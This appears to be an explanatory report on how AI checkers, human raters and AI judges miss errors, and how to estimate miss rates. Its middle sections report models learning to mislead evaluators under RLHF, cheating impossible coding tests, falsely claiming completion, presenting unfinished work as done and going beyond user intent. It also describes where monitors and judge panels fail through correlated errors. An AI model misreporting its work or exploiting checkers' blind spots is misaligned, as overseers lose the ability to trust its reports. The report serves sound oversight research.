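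Testing the checker before training could easily miss the problem. Training reduces errors only if J, a quantity from *Rate or Fate?*, is above zero, and here it starts at 0.46. But J depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and once only the persuasive ones are left, it falls to 0.7 − 0.8, or −0.1.

The example also leaves out answers that are both correct and persuasive. Suppose that one of the 60 correct answers in every 100 is persuasive, and that the checker accepts these 90% of the time. Persuasive errors then peak at about 43% of all answers in round 17, and fall to 8% by round 40 as persuasive correct answers replace the rest. So strong selection does the most lasting damage on questions where the model can't find the right answer at all. It also does considerable temporary damage where the model finds a plausible wrong answer much more easily.

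### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes models better at misleading real people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is usually supplied through a reward model.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, which are small and now several generations old.

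For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote 2.4 simple tests each on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

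They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned a bonus. The evaluation covered 250 questions per task, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

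| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Real accuracy barely changed. The figures for wrong answers accepted come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than guessing. Because about half of the reading answers were wrong, evaluators with that error rate must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, the reverse of what they did before training.

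The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change. Reinforcement learning as such does not explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. On the reading task, both the original and the trained model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and cited plausible statistics. In programming, the original's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's faulty programs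 passed all of them. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program misled evaluators and the original's did not, although the trained model's passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

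### A replication with the opposite result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on these experiments but ended up disputing them. The training code for the reading task cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that too little remained to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story.

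The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training could reward little except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training against the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

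A further run kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was still missing. The decline in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author said the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They reply that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was true, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. A developer who found a reward model grading answers about a text it had not been given would surely consider this a bug.

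The replication covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment has a milder version of the same fault, because about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit. Programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Nobody has rerun that experiment without the limits, so its result is uncertain but not refuted.

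The faults undermine the claim that ordinary training produced the effect, and they probably inflated its size. They matter less for the experiment's findings about people. Readers had the whole passage, though three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and they accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The broken set-up also resembles what can happen without any bug when a question is beyond the model's ability and the rater cannot check the answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

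### When nobody has an answer key

Both sets of researchers could measure accuracy because their questions had known answers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work where the answers aren't known. They argue that letting AI agents do a growing share of safety research, a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, could produce compelling but badly wrong conclusions even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

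The argument starts from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus has no precise criteria either, but people do it well, so it is easy to supervise. It is much harder to judge how far an honesty test on today's model predicts the behaviour of a more capable successor, because nobody can safely put the successor in a position to do serious harm and see what happens.

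People have often misjudged research for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and the idea was given up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. It is less clear how much AI safety research is like this. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, regards a lot of it as normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though he expects some other kinds to be especially hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects itself over time, but worry that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

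Agents trained on flawed judgements will make corresponding mistakes. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is a good example from a real product, better than the disputed reading experiment. How strongly the effect applies to research is unknown, because much of an agent's training uses tasks with reliable tests.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation shifts the remaining errors towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers also want to satisfy their reviewers, but training optimises an agent's output for approval more strongly. In the worked example, persuasive errors rise from 25% to 84% of all errors after one round of selection.

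In that same round, however, total error falls from 40% to 18%. Concentration describes the mix of errors, not their number. Bowkis and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewed AI research would contain more errors than reviewed human research, but establishing this would require knowing how many errors get past review in each case, and they have no measurements of that. Even if each error were harder for a reviewer to catch, the reviewed research could still be more reliable because there were fewer errors to begin with.

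Even without selection, an agent may make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. This error would not be on a reviewer's checklist, though it is trivial to fix once somebody notices it. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how common such mistakes are. Strange mistakes can also be easier to notice than familiar ones, so it is unclear whether they escape review more often overall.

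Volume is a more straightforward concern. An agent that makes half as many errors per paper as a person but writes ten times as many papers makes five times as many errors in total. Reviewers with a long queue may also spend less time on each paper and miss a larger share of the errors. If agents begin to design the measures researchers use to judge progress, a flaw in one measure will also affect all later work that optimises against it.

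Finally, the solutions for systems far more capable than people may rest on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow, in which case reviewers could not identify an error even with unlimited time. This is a prediction about future research, and no current measurements support it. Better-motivated or less hurried reviewers would help less with this problem than with the others. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that errors shared by many studies can distort an overall safety assessment even when each study is sound.

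### Error rates in recent models

Bowkis and colleagues cite two rates from programming tasks with no honest solution as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for the model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples, and OpenAI published this result in the model's system card.

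The testers knew that success was impossible, so they could recognise every claim of success as false. The figures therefore measure how often a model tries to appear successful when it cannot succeed, not how often it fools anybody. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are "relatively easy to catch", but expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

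How often models cheat varies a great deal. Telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat reduced its cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.5 lied clearly more often than GPT-5.4, which lied in 7% of samples, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which lied in 10%. However, GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in any of Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

Rates in ordinary work are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. This rate was higher than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended.

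Some other measures have improved sharply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for the later Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The drop from 65.2% to 4.6% may well reflect a real gain in honesty, but all of these rates include only what the evaluators could recognise. In the first two rounds of the worked example, obvious errors fall from 30% of answers to 0.2% while persuasive ones rise from 10% to 17.8%. Evaluators who recognised only the obvious errors would report a proportionally larger improvement than Anthropic's. To tell whether a model has become more honest or its errors have become harder to recognise, somebody has to measure the errors that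 look correct, for instance on tasks that experts can mark reliably but ordinary reviewers cannot.

Without such measurements, the most relevant evidence is anecdotal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is one researcher's account of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long and difficult projects. The models often left out the hard parts of a task and presented it as finished. The researcher thought the apparent quality of the models' outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially where the work was hard to check.

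The author also used separate AI models as reviewers. They gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. On harder projects, their ratings could have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results achieved less but looked better, which is the condition described at the start of this section. The reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if they hadn't been told to look for it, and they occasionally missed it even when told exactly what kind to look for.

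These are one person's impressions from unusually demanding use, and some are encouraging. When the author asked a model whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically said right away that it had not. In April 2026 the author estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. But Redwood Research's account also predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the result, and checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work.

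## Measuring how much a checker misses

A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that it passes as correct. In the earlier notation, where D is the share of answers with detected errors and U the share with undetected ones, the miss rate is m = U/(D + U). Anyone who knows m can work out the undetected errors from the detected ones, because

U = D × m/(1 − m).

If a checker misses 30% of all errors and has found 35 real ones, it has missed 35 × 0.3/0.7 = 15 others. But it records every missed error as a correct answer, so its miss rate can't be calculated from its own records.

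If a more reliable checker exists, such as an expert or a program that can test the answer, developers can have it re-mark a random sample of the answers that passed to estimate how many errors the first checker missed. This estimate is only as accurate as the new marks. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, comparing an AI judge with fallible people measures how often the judge agrees with them, not how often it is right. Often nobody can mark the answers reliably, or the people who can are too expensive to use on more than a few answers, so developers have to estimate the miss rate another way.

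### Planted errors

Developers can insert errors of their own and count how many the checker finds. Software engineers did this in the 1970s by adding bugs to a program before testing it, an idea they borrowed from an American air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert. If the checker finds k of the K planted errors and n natural ones, then

estimated number of natural errors = n × K/k.

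Suppose a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors and reports 35 natural ones. If the reviewer also caught 70% of the natural errors, there are 35 × 100/70 = 50 of them, and 15 are still undetected. Because of chance, a measured catch rate of 70% on 100 planted errors is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 78%, which would mean there are about 45 to 58 natural errors.

Planting more errors narrows that range, but the estimate still assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to spot. If the reviewer catches only 35% of natural errors, there are 100 of them, twice the estimate. There is reason to expect a trained model's natural errors to be harder to spot than planted ones, because training has already removed the natural errors that a checker could see but has not filtered the planted ones.

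Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used planted errors to measure how well AI systems review research. Litvak listed 62 kinds of error, from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models' scores left no room for improvement. Litvak made the next ones harder, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. General-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, then reviewed the papers, and an AI judge compared their comments with the planted errors.

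| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Running the same model three times caught no more errors, but pooling the comments of every system raised the total to 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the favourable ones.

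Litvak discarded the first set of errors for being too easy, so the 71% partly depends on when Litvak stopped making them harder. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody checked all 100 errors by hand or knows how many of the systems' other comments were correct. In Litvak's view, the most important limitation is that the planted errors may not resemble the ones in real papers. The benchmark spreads its errors evenly over the categories, but the kinds that AI systems miss could be the most common in practice. One possible correction is to divide the number of errors found of each kind by the catch rate for that kind. If systems catch 10% of some kind, the estimated total is ten times the number found. This doesn't work for a kind that no system ever catches, because the number found is zero.

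*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested AI auditors on both planted and natural errors. The system has 30 AI agents write a research paper and check one another's work. In one finished paper, the researchers pointed five citations at the wrong source and stretched six claims beyond the evidence. The auditing agents flagged all eleven errors in each of three runs, a miss rate of zero on planted errors. Two people then went through five finished papers by hand and found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. For example, one sentence claimed that noisy data harms "linear classifiers", when the study had tried only one kind. The claim auditor caught three of the five. Five sentences are too few to give a reliable rate, but these errors were harder to catch because they read like fair summaries, whereas the researchers had written the planted claims to be wrong.

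Even a well-measured miss rate applies only to the mix of errors it was measured on. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so developers cannot in general reuse rates measured on one AI agent for another. Suppose a judge misses 20% of model A's errors and 60% of model B's, and A is wrong 10% of the time and B 15%. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, it rejects 8% of A's answers and 6% of B's. A developer who assumes a 20% miss rate for both models will estimate their error rates at 10% and 7.5%, and choose B, the worse model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a reversal of this kind on real data.

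Training can cause the same problem within a single model. In the previous section's example, where selection favoured persuasive errors, the checker misses 24% of errors at the start and 80% once only the persuasive ones remain, so a miss rate measured before training would be far too low by the end.

### Comparing two reviewers

If two reviewers check the same work separately, we can estimate how many errors it contains without planting any. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15, so A seems to catch about two thirds of the errors. If A's 20 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 30.

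The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in 1975, and Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. Let e be the unknown number of errors, and let p and q be the probabilities that A and B find any given one. A then finds about pe errors and B about qe. If they work independently, they both find about pqe. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves e, so

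e ≈ (found by A × found by B)/(found by both) = 20 × 15/10 = 30.

Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain undiscovered. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long applied it to the defects that different inspectors find in a program.

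The estimate is rough because there are so few errors, and its standard error is about four. The Chapman estimate, a variant that still works when the reviewers find no errors in common, gives 29.5. Klazar proves that Pólya's formula is usually close when there are many errors, but the bounds in the proof are too loose to guarantee anything for a text with 30.

The formula can fail much more badly if some errors are invisible to both reviewers. Suppose the document contains 40 more errors that neither reviewer could ever recognise. A still finds 20, B finds 15 and they share 10, so the estimate is still 30, although there are now 70 errors. The reviewers appear to have missed 5 of 30 errors (17%), but they have actually missed 45 of 70 (64%). The seven omissions were errors of this kind for the systems that Litvak tested, so comparing the systems' comments with one another would never have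 exposed them.

Errors that are merely hard to see also make the estimate too low. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors, 32.5 of which the other also finds, so the formula gives about 62 errors instead of 100.

Other violations of the assumptions make the estimate too high. If B's list also contains five false alarms, it has 20 entries instead of 15, and the formula gives 20 × 20/10 = 40. The estimate also rises when reviewers look for different things, because they find few of the same errors. The study of the Lean formalization describes earlier work that compared two automatic searches for citations, one by label and one by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who has cited something one way has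 no need to cite it the other way. With AI reviewers, an estimate that is too low is the greater concern, because models trained on similar data may well miss the same errors.

### Agreement without an answer key

Statisticians can also use a latent-class model to try to estimate three things at once: how many answers are wrong, how many errors each checker misses and how many correct answers it rejects. The classes are "right" and "wrong", and they are "latent" because nobody observes which class an answer belongs to.

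Take two checkers, and let w be the share of answers that are wrong. Checker 1 rejects a wrong answer with probability s₁ and a correct one with probability f₁, and checker 2 does so with probabilities s₂ and f₂. Suppose the checkers are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one checker's verdict tells us nothing more about the other's. Then the share of answers that both reject is

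s₁s₂w + f₁f₂(1 − w).

Similar formulas give the shares that only the first checker rejects, only the second rejects, and neither rejects. Because the four shares add up to 1, only three of the equations are independent, too few to find five unknowns.

Hui and Walter solved this in 1980 by applying the same two tests to two populations, which here could be the answers of a strong model and a weak one. The second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own error rate, which makes six of each. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to blood tests, lists its three assumptions. The populations must differ in how common the disease is, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true condition. The second assumption is doubtful for AI judges, since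 a judge may well miss a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method uses the verdicts of several raters. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to raters who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Users of the method must also assume that raters reject wrong answers more often than correct ones, because otherwise the data would fit just as well with "right" and "wrong" swapped. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) writes this assumption as J > 0, which is also the condition under which training on a noisy checker reduces errors.

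Independence given the truth is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The model in the earlier example gives 60% correct answers, 30% obvious errors and 10% convincing errors. Suppose three checkers each independently catch 90% of the obvious errors, but never catch a convincing error and never reject a correct answer. Their verdicts look exactly as they would if 30% of answers were wrong and each checker missed 10% of the errors, so the latent-class model estimates those rates. In fact, 40% of answers are wrong, and each checker misses 13 out of every 40 errors, or 32.5%. The method groups convincing errors with correct answers because the checkers accept both, and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

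Latent-class models are common in medicine. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a milder form of this problem. Each simulation applied five tests to 500 patients, and in some simulations four of the tests tended to err on the same patients. Models that wrongly assumed the tests erred independently gave biased estimates of their accuracy. The paper recommends allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain. Its own models allow for dependence among the four related tests, which are based on blood tests for antibodies, but treat the fifth, based on growing bacteria in a culture, as independent of the rest. A comparable AI panel would combine several language models with a checker that works quite differently, such as a program that runs the code.

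If nobody is willing to assume anything about how checkers' errors are related to each other or to the truth, agreement carries no information about the error rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that any pattern of verdicts, from any number of models, then fits every error rate from 0 to 100%, because the verdicts might have nothing to do with the truth. Evidence from outside the panel can narrow the range. Suppose a checker rejects a share r of all answers, and tests on known cases show that it catches at least a share a of the errors and accepts at least a share b of the correct answers. The true error rate then lies between

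(r + b − 1)/b and r/a.

With r = 30%, a = 75% and b = 95%, the range is 26% to 40%. This doesn't assume independence, but someone has to test the checker on known errors to obtain a, which is just 1 minus the highest plausible miss rate.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

If language models rarely made the same mistakes, comparing them would work reasonably well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

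Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. A similarity of zero therefore means that the models being compared are no more alike than chance would make them. In the study, AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and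 Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

More recent work has looked at whole panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes to which the panel is equivalent:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

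All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Dawid and Skene's method and other established ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, the "correct" labels were the majority verdicts of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be closer to differences of opinion.

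Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%, so measuring models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong on the same problems.

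For two checkers, the effect of correlation has an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study false claims that two models both accept. If the checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, both will miss 4% if their misses are independent, and 8.8% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.3. Capture–recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between the checkers' findings. It assumes independence, so it underestimates how many errors both miss when ρ is 0.3. Out of 1,000 errors, each checker finds 800 and 688 are found by both, which gives an estimated total of 930. Together they find 912, so they appear to have missed 18 errors when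 they have actually missed 88.

Developers often hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families. In tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two checkers that each miss 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving each miss rate reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate second checker will often help more than a less similar one.

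Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that two models share some errors. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. One of the two statements must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. The rate of such cases is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify at least 11% as false without any labels. The check cannot catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. If developers train a model to be consistent, nearly all its remaining errors will be of this kind, and the lower bound will fall towards zero however many errors the models share.

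### Giving the checker help

Developers can also try to lower the miss rate by giving a human checker an AI critic, a model that points out possible errors. Suppose a person working alone misses a share m of the errors. The critic flags a share r of those, and the person accepts a valid flag with probability a. The new miss rate is

m × (1 − r × a).

If a person misses 40% of errors when working alone, a critic flags 70% of those, and the person accepts 80% of the valid flags, the miss rate falls to 17.6%. If the critic tends to overlook the same errors as the person and flags only 30% of those the person missed, the miss rate falls only to 30.4%. The critic's catch rate on errors the person would have missed therefore matters more than its overall catch rate.

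In Litvak's recent benchmark, the best AI critic found 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. This large gain from pooling is compatible with Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two, because a majority vote needs most of the judges to be right, whereas a search for errors needs only one system to make the right comment. However, the eleven entries in Litvak's ranking made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms. A human reviewer would have to sort through all of them, and Litvak did not test how many of the 93 errors such a reviewer would accept as real.

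A critic can also choose which answers an expert should look at. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the answers that the expert does not review:

overall error rate × (1 − R)/(1 − b),

where b is the share of answers that the expert reviews and R is the share of all errors that those answers contain. If 10% of answers are wrong and the expert reviews a random 20%, then 10% of the rest are still wrong. If a critic instead selects a 20% that contains 60% of the errors, only 5% of the rest are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that could make such a selection among claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. On new datasets the figure fell to between 64% and 66%.

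In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This gives a persuasive false argument an opponent, which simply training a model for approval does not. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining biased AI judges, cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which dialogue with a more persuasive model led to more truthful verdicts. It also cites work in which a second model criticised an AI judge and often corrected its biased decisions.

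Debate is least useful when both models make the same mistake, because neither is likely to challenge it. Chen points out that any procedure that ends by selecting one of the models' answers, including debate, must be wrong whenever all the answers are wrong. On 5.2% of the mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong, so any two of them must both be wrong at least that often.

A third way to help a checker is to split the task into parts that are easier to check. A person who would miss an error 40% of the time when judging a whole argument might miss it only 10% of the time when examining the faulty step alone. But each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If the person wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a correct argument with 20 steps has a 33% chance of being rejected (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

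Some parts may also be almost as hard to judge as the whole, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true in safety research. The parts are harder to combine when their uncertainties are correlated.

Nguyen and Bagci's 30-agent paper-writing system is a practical test of splitting, since it checks numbers, citations, claims and figures separately. The researchers compared its papers with those of a single AI agent on two tasks. Human auditors found no wrong numbers in the 30-agent system's papers and one in the single agent's. But both averaged 1.5 errors per paper, mostly overclaims, and the 30-agent system generated about ninety times as much text.

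The auditor missed the overclaims because it compared each sentence with a list of claims that the data supported. It accepted a sentence about linear classifiers because the list contained a well-supported claim about logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. The researchers then changed the system so that it also listed what the study had not tested. With this change, the auditor caught four of the five overclaims instead of three, and wrongly flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences instead of 24. The researchers designed the change after seeing those five overclaims, so the improvement may not hold on other papers.

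The additional list helped because it contained something that the paper did not. A checker that goes through a document part by part examines only what is there, so it would need a list of what a paper should contain to catch the seven omissions in Litvak's benchmark.

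## What a clean test record says about failures not yet seen

Even a checker that misses no failures can judge only the outputs it examines. If developers test a system 1,000 times with such a checker and find no failures, the system may still fail on a later input, and the clean record only limits how often.

### Zero failures in n tests

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so we can look for the rate at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

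(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before testing.

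*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures of 29, 299 and 2,995 clean tests for upper bounds on the failure rate of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tests, so a claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 clean tests. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day could meet that standard and still fail almost 100,000 times a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, its developers would need about three billion clean tests.

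A short test record with no failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes an evaluator that wrongly admitted none of 20 components in a control condition. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of wrong admissions instead of a rate of zero, and adds that the limit is no guarantee for kinds of component that were not in the sample.

One failure in 30,000 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1 to 1.6 in 10,000. If the developers fix the cause, they can't discount the failure and keep the other 29,999 tests, because those tests were run on the system before the fix.

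The tests may be less independent than they look. Suppose the 30,000 consist of 300 prompts, each tried 100 times. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, the developers have in effect run 300 tests, and the bound is 1%, a hundred times higher. Missed errors weaken the bound too. With a miss rate of m, testers notice a failure with probability p × (1 − m), so the bound becomes

3/(n × (1 − m)).

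If a checker misses half of all errors, the upper bound that a clean test record places on the error rate doubles. If it misses 90%, the bound is ten times as high. If the checker always misses a certain kind of error, a clean record places no bound on how often that kind occurs.

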